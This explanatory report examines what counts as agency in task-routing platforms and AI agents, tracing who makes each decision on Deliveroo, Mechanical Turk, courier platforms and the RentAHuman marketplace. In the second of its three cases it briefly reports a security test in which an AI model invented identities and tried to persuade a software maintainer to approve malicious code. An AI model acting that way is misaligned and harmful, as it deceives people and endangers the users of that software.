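# What counts as agency in systems that coordinate people and in systems that act autonomously

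## The meanings of "agent" and the two kinds of system

Agency is the capacity to act, and an agent is whatever has that capacity. Philosophers, computer scientists, lawyers and economists use both words to mean rather different things, and the differences matter when someone asks whether a particular machine or organisation is an agent. Two kinds of networked system raise that question today. A task-routing platform, such as a ride-hailing service or a marketplace for small online jobs, divides work into tasks, prices them, assigns them to people and checks the results. An AI agent is software that chooses and takes a series of steps toward a goal someone has given it. Today it usually runs on a language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to produce text. When a platform moves passengers and meals across a city, it is far from clear that the platform acts, rather than its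 owners or drivers. Calling software an "AI agent" doesn't settle whether it is an agent either. Since 2026 the two kinds of system have begun to overlap, because some AI agents hire people through platforms.

### Three senses of one word

In the loosest sense, an agent is anything that causes a change in something else, as acid does in metal. Philosophers usually mean something narrower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces the standard version to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who tied action to intention around 1960. On their view, to act intentionally is to act for a reason, which consists of a goal and a belief about how to reach it. Someone who turns on a light because she wants to see, and believes that the switch works the lamp, has acted intentionally. If the light also alerts a burglar, she has alerted him too, though unintentionally. Davidson added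 that the desire and the belief must cause the movement, and in the right way. In his example, a climber intends to rid himself of the man hanging on his rope, and the intention unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. Although his motive caused his grip to loosen, loosening it was not an action.

AI textbooks define agents much more broadly. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of the field's most popular introduction, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, counts as an agent anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators, the parts that produce effects, such as a motor or a screen. The chapter describes an agent's behaviour as a function from everything it has perceived so far to its next action. In a toy example, a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares sucks if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. That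 rule contains no goal. The designer sets the goal separately, as a performance measure for judging the rule, and can choose a bad measure. If the machine is scored by the amount of dirt it collects, it does best by cleaning up, dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again.

Even a pocket calculator fits the definition, since it displays "4" after someone keys in 2 + 2. Russell and Norvig accept this because they offer the notion as a tool for analysing systems, not for dividing the world into agents and non-agents. Classifying a dispatch program as an agent in the textbook sense therefore conveys almost no information about it. Definitions across the field are similarly loose. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, find the conditions for agency in AI research significantly weaker than those for human agency; recent definitions mainly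 add that the system can split a complex task into parts and work through them with little supervision.

In law, agency is a relationship. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), an authoritative summary of American common law, defines it as arising when one person, the principal, shows assent to another person's acting on her behalf and under her control, and the other, the agent, agrees. The agent can then alter the principal's legal relations with third parties (Restatement, quoted in Desai 2026), for example by signing a contract under which the principal owes money. Economists use the term more broadly, for nearly any case in which one party delegates work to another whose information and incentives differ. Lawyers object to this broader use. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, notes that the Restatement finds no true agency between a company's shareholders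 and its directors, and quotes Lord Herschell's complaint of 1897: "No word is more commonly and constantly abused than the word 'agent'". Under the Restatement, a computer program can be neither principal nor agent; it is an instrument of whoever uses it. The Restatement qualifies this rule with the words "at present", and Kolt lists scholars on both sides, but the apparent consensus is that an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense.

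When a customer in Britain orders a meal, under Deliveroo's *Terms Of Service* (2023), "Deliveroo acts as an agent on behalf of that Partner", the partner being the restaurant. This uses "agent" in the legal sense. Under Deliveroo's terms for merchants, the restaurant authorises the company to conclude contracts in its name and collect its money, but the restaurant is responsible for supplying the food. A reader with the philosophical sense in mind could take the sentence as an admission that the platform pursues its own goals, and a reader who follows AI products could take it to mean that autonomous software handles the order. Neither conclusion follows from the sentence. Equally, the company's remark that "we simply provide the platform" doesn't show that its software steers nobody.

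Deliveroo's legal role in delivering the same order depends on the contract terms and has little to do with the app, which is the same throughout. If Deliveroo arranges the delivery, it contracts with the customer in its own right and engages a rider. If the restaurant arranges it, Deliveroo is again only the restaurant's agent. If the customer adds a tip afterwards, Deliveroo collects the money as the rider's agent.

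People merge the senses partly because the senses overlap. Riedl and Desai point out in *AI Agents and the Law* that instructions that leave much unsaid are a problem in both computer science and law, though computer scientists have thought less about an agent's loyalty and about third parties. *AI agent agency* keeps the senses apart by capitalising the legal "Agent". This report uses separate terms instead. "Agent" alone has the philosophical sense of a system that has goals and representations of its surroundings, and acts towards those goals based on those representations. "Legal agent" means someone who acts for a principal. "AI agent" is the trade name for a kind of software, which may or may not be an agent in the philosophical sense.

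### The minimal definition and Pettit's robot

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit wanted a standard of agency that companies and governments could meet as well as people. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) sets out their three conditions, which are individually necessary and together sufficient. An agent has representational states, such as a person's beliefs, which register how things are. It has motivational states, such as desires or preferences, which specify how things are to be. And it can process both kinds of state and act on them.

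Pettit illustrates the idea with a small robot. In one version, the robot puts dropped objects in a bin. In another, which comes from his book with List, it sets fallen bottles upright. Pettit says the bottle robot needs wheels to move, a mechanism to grasp and levers to lift. It must adjust its movements to each bottle's size, shape, distance and direction so that the bottle ends up standing if all goes well. To do that, it must in some sense register each situation as it is.

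The bin version works the same way. Suppose a cup lies to the robot's left today and a shoe lies behind it tomorrow. The robot needs a representation, which is a camera reading that stands for the object's position, and a motivation, which is something in it that marks "object in bin" as the state to bring about. Its control system then has to turn the difference between the object's current position and that state into movements that vary from case to case. An arm that sweeps the same arc every ten minutes may knock a cup into the bin, but it isn't an agent because it registers nothing. A camera that logs every dropped object but does nothing about it has representations but no motivation.

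The definition doesn't mention brains, feelings or language. According to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026), List holds that biological, social and electronic "hardware" can all realise agency. Critics object that this is too liberal. Davidson reserved beliefs and desires for creatures with language, which would rule out both the robot and the dog watching it. Most defenders of the standard theory are realists, meaning that they require the right internal states with the right contents. Daniel Dennett asked only whether talk of beliefs and desires yields successful predictions. These two standards probably give the same result for the bin robot, because its engineers can point to the states that function as beliefs. They may give different results for a language model, since the predictions can succeed while nobody is sure what the internal states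 represent.

Shea argues in *Representation and Agency* that the more complicated a system's machinery for choosing, the greater the risk that one of its outputs will undermine the aim of another. Complex agents therefore also need something that keeps their behaviour coherent. This problem hardly arises for a robot with one bin and one goal, but it might for a platform that serves customers, restaurants and riders at once.

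### Autonomy, intelligence, consciousness and responsibility

Autonomy is the degree to which a system proceeds without people deciding or approving its steps. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, use factory robots to distinguish it from agency. Many of these robots run for long stretches without an operator, but Chan and colleagues say they have no agency because their actions affect only the product on the line. This reason is doubtful because a robot that detects a crooked part and corrects its grip looks much like Pettit's robot. The example still holds for a welding arm that repeats one fixed path.

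A system can also have goals and plans but little autonomy. AutoGPT, an early AI agent from 2023, could take on a job such as market research and start subordinate agents to help, but, as Kolt recounts, it needed its user's consent for certain actions. A user who insisted on approving every step would cut its autonomy to almost nothing without changing its goal or plans. Miehling and colleagues also distinguish autonomy in means from autonomy in ends. The minimal definition requires a system to have goals, but not to have chosen them.

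Intelligence depends on how well a system copes, especially when things go wrong. Russell and Norvig describe the female sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to her burrow, goes in to check it, and then drags the caterpillar inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, she drags it back and checks again, even after dozens of repetitions. She tracks where the caterpillar is and works to get it underground, which is arguably enough for agency, but she cannot learn that the plan is failing. It is harder to tell whether their dung beetle is an agent. If the ball of dung it was going to plug its nest with is taken away, it goes through the motions of plugging anyway, so one may wonder whether it was acting for a goal or following a routine. A program that rates chess positions better than any grandmaster but does nothing with the ratings is intelligent without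 being an agent.

Agency on this definition does not require consciousness, since the bin robot would work just as well if it felt nothing. List also counts firms, courts and states as agents, and few people suppose that a firm has experiences beyond those of its staff. According to Fourie's summary, Manuel Velasquez objects that only conscious minds literally have intentions, and that people ascribe them to corporations in an "as-if" sense. Someone who accepts this objection will call the firm and the robot as-if agents, but will not change their predictions of how either behaves.

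Moral responsibility requires more than agency. A toddler who empties a cupboard to reach the biscuits is an agent, but nobody blames her for the mess as they would blame an adult. The law makes a similar distinction. Fourie points out that children hold rights but generally cannot make contracts or answer for their acts as adults do. Responsibility can also fall on someone who did not perform the act, as when an employer pays for the harm that a carelessly chosen employee causes. Chan and colleagues insist that attributing agency to a software system does not shift any moral responsibility from people to the system.

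### Three cases

People do nearly all the visible work on a courier or ride-hailing platform. Someone who calls the platform an agent could argue that it keeps meals arriving whichever riders are working. Deliveroo's terms allow prices to change during the day and delivery areas to change with the weather or demand, which looks like maintaining a goal despite disturbances, as the bin robot does. Someone who disagrees could answer that the managers and riders are agents but the platform is not, because the managers have the goals, the riders find the routes, and the software between them applies a rule that turns inputs into outputs.

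The second case is an AI agent working alone at a computer. An early example was OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, which typed, clicked and scrolled in a web browser to order groceries or book flights. The argument for agency is that such software chooses its own steps. Fourie cites a report by the UK's AI Security Institute on a security test of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. The model researched the people who maintained a piece of software, invented several identities and tried to persuade one maintainer to approve malicious code. Fourie is cautious about relying on a single anecdote, but reads these steps as goals nobody had programmed. The argument against agency is that people set the overall goal, and that it is unsettled whether anything inside the model amounts to a belief or an aim. Barandiaran and Almendros, also cited by Fourie, set conditions on a system's boundaries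 and norms and conclude that current language models are not agents, though a conclusion about the model alone does not necessarily apply to a model with memory and tools.

In the third case, an AI agent hires a person. Suppose a user wants a signed form delivered to an office across town by five. The software cannot carry paper, so it posts the errand on a platform, picks a courier, pays her and asks for a photograph of the receipt. The software looks like an agent because it chose the means and the test of success, and would have hired someone else if the courier had not turned up. A sceptic will reply that the courier exercised the judgement that mattered, because she found the building and talked her way past the front desk. The sceptic can add that the software legally hired nobody, since under the Restatement a program cannot be a principal. Kolt leaves open whether an AI agent may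 delegate to people. Someone might also hold that the user, software and courier together make up one larger agent.

### Why the verdict matters

Calling something an agent implies predictions about what it will do. If someone moves the bin and the robot can see where it has gone, a robot that is an agent will carry the cup to the new place, while one running a fixed routine will drop it on the floor where the bin used to be. Similarly, when a bridge closes, a courier platform that aims to get meals delivered will find another way to get them across, while one that only applies an assignment rule will keep sending riders to the bridge until an engineer rewrites the rule. In practice, the riders may well find the detour themselves, and then an observer can't tell from the deliveries which kind of software the platform runs.

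Whether a person counts as part of a system also changes what we say the system can do. If an AI agent includes the courier it hired, the agent can deliver a form across town. Otherwise, the software can order the delivery, as any customer can, but it is the courier who can deliver the form.

Talk of AI agency raises two conflicting worries about accountability. Some critics call AI agency a myth that hides the people who build these systems and the often exploited labour that keeps them running. Chan and colleagues agree about the labour but draw the opposite conclusion, arguing that people who rule out machine agency beforehand will not notice when they are handing decisions over to machines. If a courier is hurt on an errand that software ordered, calling the software an agent does not by itself rule out a claim against the user, the platform or the company that made the software.

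## Tracing who makes each decision

A ride ordered through an app involves many decisions, some by people and some by software: what the trip should cost, which driver should get the request, whether that driver takes it, and which streets to use. Saying that "the platform sent a car" groups these decisions under one name. Anyone who wants to judge whether the platform acts has to separate them first. Otherwise "the platform" may mean the company at one step of the argument and its software or its drivers at the next.

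A decision here is any point where more than one thing could have happened and somebody or something determined which one did. The definition is deliberately minimal, so dispatch software that assigns a driver has made a decision whether or not it pursues a goal, which requires a separate test.

Naming one person or system per decision is rarely enough, so it helps to record who decided the particular case, who set the rule, and who could have refused or reversed the result. Suppose a library's computer charges a reader 40 pence for a late book. The computer determined the amount she owed, a committee set the rate years ago, and the librarian at the desk can waive the fine. A record that names only the computer omits the committee, which is the group the reader should write to if she thinks the fines are unfair.

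### The steps of paid work on a platform

Paid work follows much the same steps on every platform, but who takes each step varies. Somebody wants a result, splits the job into tasks and prices them. Tasks are matched with workers, a worker does the task, and somebody checks it, pays for it and perhaps rates the worker.

Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs that opened in 2005, leaves most decisions to its users. Say a museum wants descriptions of 10,000 old photographs. The museum (the "requester") makes each photograph a task, writes the instructions and offers perhaps ten cents a task. Workers choose tasks from the listings, and the museum accepts or rejects each description. In *Beyond Mechanical Turk* (2015), Vakharia and Lease compared the marketplace with seven rivals. They found that Mechanical Turk gave little guidance on pricing, could not route a task to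 a suitable worker, and had no built-in way to organise complex jobs or test quality. Requesters could influence the matching by screening workers with qualification tests, but workers chose among the tasks open to them.

Mechanical Turk barely counts as a task-routing platform on that description, because its users divided, priced, assigned and checked the work themselves. It was closer to a noticeboard with a payment system. Any purpose the museum's project appears to have comes from the museum.

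Other people then wrote software for the steps that Amazon had left open. *Soylent*, by Bernstein, Little and colleagues, describes a word processor that lets a writer call on Mechanical Turk workers to shorten, proofread or otherwise edit parts of a document. To get decent work from strangers, the team devised a procedure called Find-Fix-Verify, which splits an editing job into stages of producing text and stages of reviewing it. To shorten a paragraph, workers in the Find stage mark the passages that could be shorter. In the Fix stage, workers rewrite only those passages. In the Verify stage, workers reject any rewrites that spoil the grammar or change the meaning. According to a summary on a university class blog, *Reflection on “Soylent”*, shortened texts were 78 to 90 per cent of their original length, and the proofreading caught 67 per cent of errors.

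In Soylent, the writer decides what to ask for and whether to keep the result. The designers decided that no rewrite goes into the document unreviewed. Crowd workers make every judgement about English, and the software passes text from one stage to the next. No single worker decides how the finished paragraph reads, because the worker who marks a clumsy sentence may never see its replacement. A list of who decides what in Soylent therefore includes the crowd three times, each time for a different task.

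Courier platforms go much further than Mechanical Turk, using software for the pricing and matching that requesters and workers there do themselves. Researchers call this algorithmic management, in which software allocates tasks to people, tracks their work, and ranks or rates them afterwards. *Platform workers and digital agency* (Alasoini, Immonen and colleagues, 2023) compared four labour platforms in Finland, using the companies' web pages and 32 interviews with workers. On the two food-delivery platforms, Alpha and Beta (both pseudonyms), the company sets both the customer's price and the courier's pay, an algorithm allocates the deliveries, and the customer cannot influence who brings the food. Beta has told its couriers that only their availability and their distance from the pick-up point affect who gets an order. Alpha ranks its couriers every two weeks, partly on customers' ratings,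 and lets the highest-ranked book shifts first.

The person who supplies the information for a decision may not be the one who makes it. Suppose a customer gives a courier two stars because the soup was cold, and the courier gets worse shifts the next week. The company decided that shifts should depend on ratings, and its software calculated how her rating changed the courier's ranking. The customer only rated the delivery, and may not have known that ratings affect shifts.

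Couriers can refuse an order, but Alpha automatically puts anyone who refuses three in a row on a forced break. Some couriers avoid this by taking a break of their own at the right moment and logging in again. Refusing is therefore a real decision that carries a penalty, and although the company sets the penalty, it doesn't fully control how couriers respond.

The phrase "the platform matches workers to jobs" leaves unclear who does the matching. An algorithm does it on the first platform, but people do it on the other two. On Gamma, a worldwide marketplace for skilled freelancers, clients and freelancers find each other and negotiate the terms, though the company checks their messages for contact details and requires payment through its system. On Delta, which supplies temporary managers, staff read the applications and choose which ones the client will see.

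This evidence is limited. Alasoini and colleagues interviewed only ten couriers, recruited through invitations from the companies, and couriers on both platforms said they did not know how orders reached them. Information about the matching rule, which matters most here, comes largely from the companies.

Alasoini and colleagues also caution, following earlier sociologists, that platforms spread control among clients and workers while keeping power for themselves. That is a good reason not to judge who controls a system by who makes the most decisions. A courier makes hundreds in a shift, about kerbs, doorbells and traffic lights. The company may make only one that week, to change the pay per kilometre, but that decision can outweigh all of the courier's.

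### Two riders and two drivers

A small example shows what dispatch software contributes. A ride-hailing service has two passengers waiting, riders A and B, and two free drivers. The driving times in minutes are:

| | Driver 1 | Driver 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rider A | 2 | 3 |
| Rider B | 4 | 9 |

If the software serves A first and sends the nearest car, driver 1 reaches A in 2 minutes. That leaves driver 2 for B, who waits 9 minutes, for a total wait of 11. If the software assigns both requests together, it can send driver 2 to A and driver 1 to B. A then waits 3 minutes, one more than before, and B waits 4, five fewer than before, for a total of 7.

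The aim of the smallest total time should be attributed to the firm, and the particular pairing to the software. The times and the aim together determine the pairing, but nobody at the firm knew that A and B existed, let alone that driver 2 should fetch A. The engineers can foresee what sort of pairing the software will produce but not which one, because even ten riders and ten drivers can be paired in 3,628,800 ways.

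The firm also makes a choice when it decides to add up the minutes, because a simple sum treats a minute of A's time as worth the same as a minute of B's. Suppose A pays for a priority service and the firm counts each of her minutes as *w* minutes of anyone else's. Sending the nearest car to A then gives a total of 2*w* + 9, and matching the riders jointly gives 3*w* + 4. If *w* is more than 5, the first total is smaller, so the best solution would leave B to wait nine minutes. The software would find that solution as reliably as it finds the joint match when everyone's minutes count equally.

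The firm also decides how long the software should hold a request before assigning a driver. If A asks first and driver 1 sets off at once, the better pairing is no longer possible when B asks. Suppose the software holds A's request for one minute, and B's request arrives just as the minute ends with probability *p*. If it does, the total is 1 + 3 + 4 = 8 minutes instead of 11, a saving of three. If it doesn't, A has waited an extra minute without any benefit. Holding is worth it on average when 3*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above one quarter. An engineer may set the length of the hold by hand or write a program that adjusts it from past data. An engineer who writes the program still chooses what it should improve.

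The riders choose to request a car and can cancel. The drivers have more influence on the outcome. If driver 1 turns down the trip to B, the only way left to serve both riders is to send driver 1 to A and driver 2 to B, which brings the total back to 11 minutes. If driver 1 takes a minute to refuse and driver 2 has not yet left, each rider loses that minute too, and the total rises to 13. Suppose driver 1 accepts with probability *q*. Offering the joint match has a lower expected total than sending the nearest car only if 7*q* + 13(1 − *q*) is less than 11, so *q* must be above one third.

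A firm that wants drivers to follow its solution therefore has a reason to try to influence *q*. It can pay more for long pick-ups, or penalise refusals as Alpha does. Driver 1 still makes the decision, but under terms the firm set to influence it.

### The loop of an AI agent

The same analysis applies to an AI agent, although most of its steps happen inside one computer session. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, describe a loop in which the language model chooses a step, the step has some effect, and the model uses the observed result to choose again. A layer of ordinary software, which engineers call the harness, sits between the model and the outside world. It contains the standing instructions, the list of actions the model may use, the memory, any spending limits or approval steps, and the rule for when to stop. Zhu and Cai list separately the person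 or institution that delegates the job and supplies the objective and the authority to pursue it.

Suppose a user asks a model to book the cheapest train from Leeds to Bristol that arrives before noon on Friday. She sets the goal but doesn't say how to reach it, so the model plans to search a booking site, compare the fares and buy a ticket. It then writes out its first action, a search, and the harness checks that searches are permitted and runs it. If the engineers gave the harness no way to pay, the model can't buy the ticket, whatever its plan.

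The site returns a page of fares. The harness determines how much of the page the model receives, so if it cuts the page off after twenty fares, the model will choose among those twenty. Then the cheapest train sells out halfway through the booking, and the model has to revise its plan. It finds another fare at nearly the same price, with a six-minute change at Birmingham. The user never said whether she minds a tight connection, so the model decides for her unless it asks. Before the payment goes through, the harness may pause for her approval. The run ends when the model reports that it has finished, when it reaches a limit on steps or money, or when the user interrupts.

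The harness is easy to overlook. Zhu and Cai point to SWE-agent, a system for fixing software faults, whose designers gave the model commands made for it instead of tools meant for people. Work on such coding agents showed that changing the interface can appreciably change the results even when the model stays the same. So some of what a user takes for the model's good judgement is the work of engineers who decided what the model could see and do.

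The dispatch example and the train booking differ most in when the open questions are settled. The firm settles them before the dispatch software runs, including whether A's minute is worth more than B's, and gives the software its aim as a quantity. The train request is one sentence of English, and the model settles much of what it leaves open during the booking, in ways that neither the user nor the engineers chose. The entry "software" therefore covers more in the second list than in the first, though this doesn't prove that the model has goals of its own.

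Zhu and Cai warn against two mistakes about human involvement. One is to treat every human intervention as evidence that the system is not an agent. A user who answers a question about which Friday she meant hasn't taken over the planning. The other is to treat a stop button as proof of effective control. Someone who approves forty payments in a row without reading them decides in name only. In an actual case, it helps to find out whether the person with the veto has ever used it.

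The table below shows who normally makes each decision in each case. Where a rule largely determines the decision, the table also says who wrote the rule.

| Decision | Mechanical Turk, as of 2015 | Courier or ride-hailing platform | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What result to aim for | Requester | Customer, for each order; firm, for the service as a whole | User |
| How to split the work | Requester, or added software such as Soylent | Firm: one trip or delivery is one task | Model |
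| What to pay or spend | Requester | Software, by the firm's pricing rule | Model, within limits from the user or the harness |
| Who or what does the next step | Worker, if the requester's tests allow it | Software, by the firm's matching rule; the driver may refuse | Model, from the actions that the harness permits |
| How to carry out the step | Worker | Driver or courier | The program or website that the model calls on |
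| Whether the result will do | Requester | Customer, through ratings; software, through tracking | Model, an automatic check or the user |
| What to do after a failure | Requester | Software, which offers the job to someone else | Model |
| When to stop | Requester | Software, when the driver reports the job done | Model, a limit in the harness or the user |

### RentAHuman

RentAHuman, a marketplace that lets AI agents hire people, combines the two kinds of list. Two software engineers, Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani, launched it on 1 February 2026. Much as on Mechanical Turk, whoever posts a task sets the price, waits for applicants and checks the work. Its new feature is that software can take the requester's place at each step.

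Becher (2026) explains how that works in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'*. A developer first connects an AI agent to the site through a programming interface, which is a set of commands that one program offers to others. RentAHuman offers a conventional web interface and one that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside tools. The agent can then search the profiles by location and hourly rate. It messages a person who stands out or, if no one does, posts a task, which the site calls a bounty, and picks from those who apply. The money goes into escrow, meaning the site holds it during the work. The worker does the job and uploads proof, typically a photograph with a time or place attached. If the agent judges that the proof matches the task, its approval releases the payment.

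On this account, software can make every decision from the search to the payment, but it doesn't have to. RentAHuman's front page, *Hire humans for any task*, addresses most of the steps to a person, who sets the task and the proof she wants, reviews the evidence, and approves the payment. For the matching, she may choose somebody nearby "or let your AI agent make the match". API Evangelist's *Rentahuman* (2026), a profile of the site's programming interfaces, mentions spending controls on the agent's wallet, and its recommended rules for agents keep a person involved in one of nine operations. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) notes that the agent usually works for the company or developer that connected it.

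The same posting can therefore have different histories. A task might offer $20 for a photograph of a shop window. A man may have wanted the photograph, written the posting himself and told his AI agent to put it online. Or he may have asked the agent whether the shop had reopened, and the agent, finding nothing on the web, concluded that somebody would have to go and look. In the first case the agent only published the posting, while in the second it decided that the job needed a person, which is a much larger share of a requester's work. A worker can't tell from the posting which of these happened.

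Reports from the site's first weeks differ on whether agents or people were making the decisions. Semafor reported in February 2026 that an agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid a person to bring more. If that is accurate, the organisers decided to hold the convention and the agent decided that it needed more beer, though Semafor did not report whether an organiser approved the order. Becher recounts that Reece Rogers, a journalist at *Wired*, offered himself for hire and found human founders micromanaging supposedly autonomous bots to promote their own AI companies. In *RentAHuman*, a page on the website of its investor Y Combinator, the company lists an AI-managed laundromat among its live experiments. The laundromat would be a good case for tracing who makes each decision, but only with a record of who overruled the AI manager and how often.

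### How many of the tasks come from software

A few anecdotes can't show what is usual, and the best count so far is from the site's third week. On 20 February 2026, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded all 303 postings that RentAHuman's public interface returned. Each included an account identifier whose prefix showed how the account had connected. Forty-seven postings came through MCP and 52 through the conventional programming interface, for a total of 99, or 32.7 per cent. The other 204 came through the website.

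The identifiers are a fairly trustworthy record of the channel, because the site's server appears to assign them according to how an account logs in. Mehta and Deshkumar call their figure a lower bound on automated posting, since a program that operates an ordinary web browser would look like a person using the website. As a measure of who decides, though, the figure could be too high or too low. A person can write a task and send it through a programming interface, and the posting then counts among the 99.

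Mehta and Deshkumar found several further signs of automation. The busiest MCP account put up 20 postings with a median gap of 28 seconds, and many titles were nearly identical. Some postings told workers to send their results to an address that always refers to the sender's own computer, so the results would have reached nobody. A person checking the advertisement would probably have caught that. These signs are good evidence that programs uploaded the postings, but much weaker evidence about who decided to post them, because a person could write twenty advertisements in an afternoon and have a script upload them in ten minutes.

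The sample also limits what we can conclude from the share. It consists of everything visible at one moment on a site less than three weeks old, and Mehta and Deshkumar treat it as a convenience sample. More than half of the postings date from 5 to 9 February, when programs were unusually active. Among those from 10 February onwards, the share from programming interfaces was 24.3 per cent. The 99 postings came from 28 accounts, and the five busiest accounted for 49 of them, so a few enthusiasts could have changed the share substantially.

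YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, collected 981 listings on 31 May 2026, all but one from RentAHuman, and kept the 779 that advertised a task for somebody to do. The sites' own data labelled the poster as an agent or a bot in 72 of these, about 9 per cent, under 20 displayed names. This figure can't be compared directly with the higher share that Mehta and Deshkumar found in February, when 99 of 303 postings came through a programming interface, because it counts labels rather than channels. In the February data, 300 of the 303 postings were labelled "human", including all 99 that came through the interface. Users or the platforms supply the labels, and YeckehZaare warns that they do not establish who designed or controlled a task. The two studies therefore do not show whether software's share rose or fell between February and May.

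YeckehZaare's listings give some evidence about the checking step. Of the 779 tasks, 57.8 per cent asked for written confirmation and only 37.1 per cent for a photograph, although most descriptions of the site mention proof by photograph. A written "done" gives an AI agent very little to check, so when a task relies on one, the worker largely decides whether the work is finished.

To find out who decided on a given task, an investigator would need the poster's records of the instruction the agent received, the steps it took, and any approvals. The site's public data contains none of these.

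Claims about the marketplace's size need similar care, because profiles, postings and finished jobs are very different numbers, and a profile shows only that somebody filled in a form. The number of profiles has grown quickly. In the platform's first days, The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* reported the platform's own figures of more than 81,000 registered people and about 80 active agents. By July the platform claimed more than 776,000 sign-ups, according to JURIST, and RentAHuman's front page has since listed over 787,000 profiles.

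Postings number in the hundreds. Press reports in February and March gave figures of more than 11,000 advertised jobs, but those figures may count places for workers rather than separate tasks, since one posting can ask for 500 people to follow a social media account. The front page showed 12,049 "total bounties" on the day Mehta and Deshkumar collected their data, and their 303 postings offered exactly that many places. Posters had already cancelled 404 of YeckehZaare's 779 tasks.

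Finished jobs are the hardest to count. In February, 37 postings had the status "completed", but 35 showed no place as filled, so the status may mean only that the poster had closed the task. Mehta and Deshkumar give conflicting totals for filled places, so those don't help either. The only overall figure comes from Tani, who told Becher in March that people had completed more than 5,500 jobs. The site had about 590,000 registered workers at the time. Even if she is right and every job went to a different person, fewer than one in a hundred of those workers had done any work through the site.

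## Deciding what belongs to the system

A list of who makes each decision doesn't settle which of those people and programs are part of the system. Suppose a courier reaches a restaurant at 7:05 and reads a notice on the door saying that it has closed for a funeral. At 7:10, she reports that she can't collect the order. If couriers are part of the platform, the platform had the information that the restaurant was closed at 7:05, because one of its parts had read the notice. Otherwise, it didn't have that information until her report reached the server. An agent has representations of its surroundings, so the boundary between the system and its surroundings bears directly on whether the platform is an agent, and it has to be fixed before that question can be answered.

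### The conditions of Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) makes the boundary between an agent and its surroundings part of the definition of an agent, while most definitions take it for granted. It defines an agent as an individual that sets itself apart from its surroundings (individuality), is the source of its activity (interactional asymmetry), and regulates that activity by norms of its own (normativity).

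A desk, a lamp, a pen and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues say that an agent's boundary can't depend on an observer in this way. The observer would be an agent too, so her boundary would need another observer, and so on. A bacterium avoids the regress because it produces its own boundary. Its chemical reactions build a membrane, which keeps the chemicals close enough together for the reactions to continue. The general test is that each process in the system depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the rest. Sugar in the water outside fails this test because it doesn't depend on the reactions, although they depend on it.

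It is harder to say what makes a system the source of its activity. It needn't supply the energy, since a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind. Statistical measures of influence don't help much either, because a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it move almost identically on the way down. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look for control over the conditions of the interaction. Let *S* be the state of the agent and *E* the state of the environment. Each changes in response to both, so that d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*) and d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*), under a set of conditions *Q*. These equations treat the agent and the environment alike. The agent differs in that, at certain times, its own state changes some condition *p* in *Q*, or Δ*p* = *H*(*S*). The diver, for example, uses her leg muscles to go from standing on rock to free fall, and gravity then pulls her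 down.

The activity must also serve a norm that the system itself generates. The tremors of Parkinson's disease come from the patient's own body, but they serve no goal of hers, so they aren't actions. When a mother cat pulls a kitten close to warm it, the movement serves the kitten's needs, but it isn't the kitten's action because the mother produces it. A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions. A machine that only optimises a function someone else has fixed doesn't meet them all, so this definition is much stricter than List and Pettit's. Pettit's robot would fail it because an engineer decided that dropped objects belong in the bin.

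### Whether the choice of frame makes agency arbitrary

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that anyone applying such conditions must first make some choices. They treat the ability to adapt as a separate, fourth condition, and call the choices needed to apply all four a "reference frame".

The investigator chooses where to draw a system's boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a stick, which belongs with the person holding it for some activities and with the surroundings for others. In a learning program, an engineer can count a whole neural network as the agent or only its last few layers, and the agent's best policy may differ depending on that choice. Whether a system is the source of its actions also depends on which variables the investigator puts into a causal model.

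An observer has to choose which goal to attribute to a system, because one can describe any system with outputs as if it had a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees looks as if its goal is 20 degrees. Behaviour alone can't rule out such descriptions, since a reward function that gives zero for every outcome is consistent with anything a system does. The observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for the simplest goal. Adaptation also requires a choice. A working thermostat changes its output when the room cools but never changes the rule that determines the output, so whether it adapts depends on which of these changes the observer counts as adaptation.

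In *Agency is Distinct from Autonomy*, Cummins (2014) shows how easily redrawing a system's boundary can change whether we find an agent. If the mother cat and her kittens count as one system, the source of the movement lies inside it, and the family appears to be an agent although the kitten alone was not. Cummins concedes in a footnote that a cat family may be a poor candidate for a self-sustaining system. This weakens his example, because the kittens need their mother but she would survive without them. Still, the conditions for agency leave some room for choice, since Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often decides what counts as a changed condition and what counts as ordinary interaction.

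Agency can depend on the choice of frame and still be real, as motion does. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Similarly, it may be true both that the dispatch software isn't an agent and that the firm that runs it is one, because they are different systems. Abel and colleagues call the choices "arbitrary", but that needn't mean anyone could turn anything into an agent by picking the right frame.

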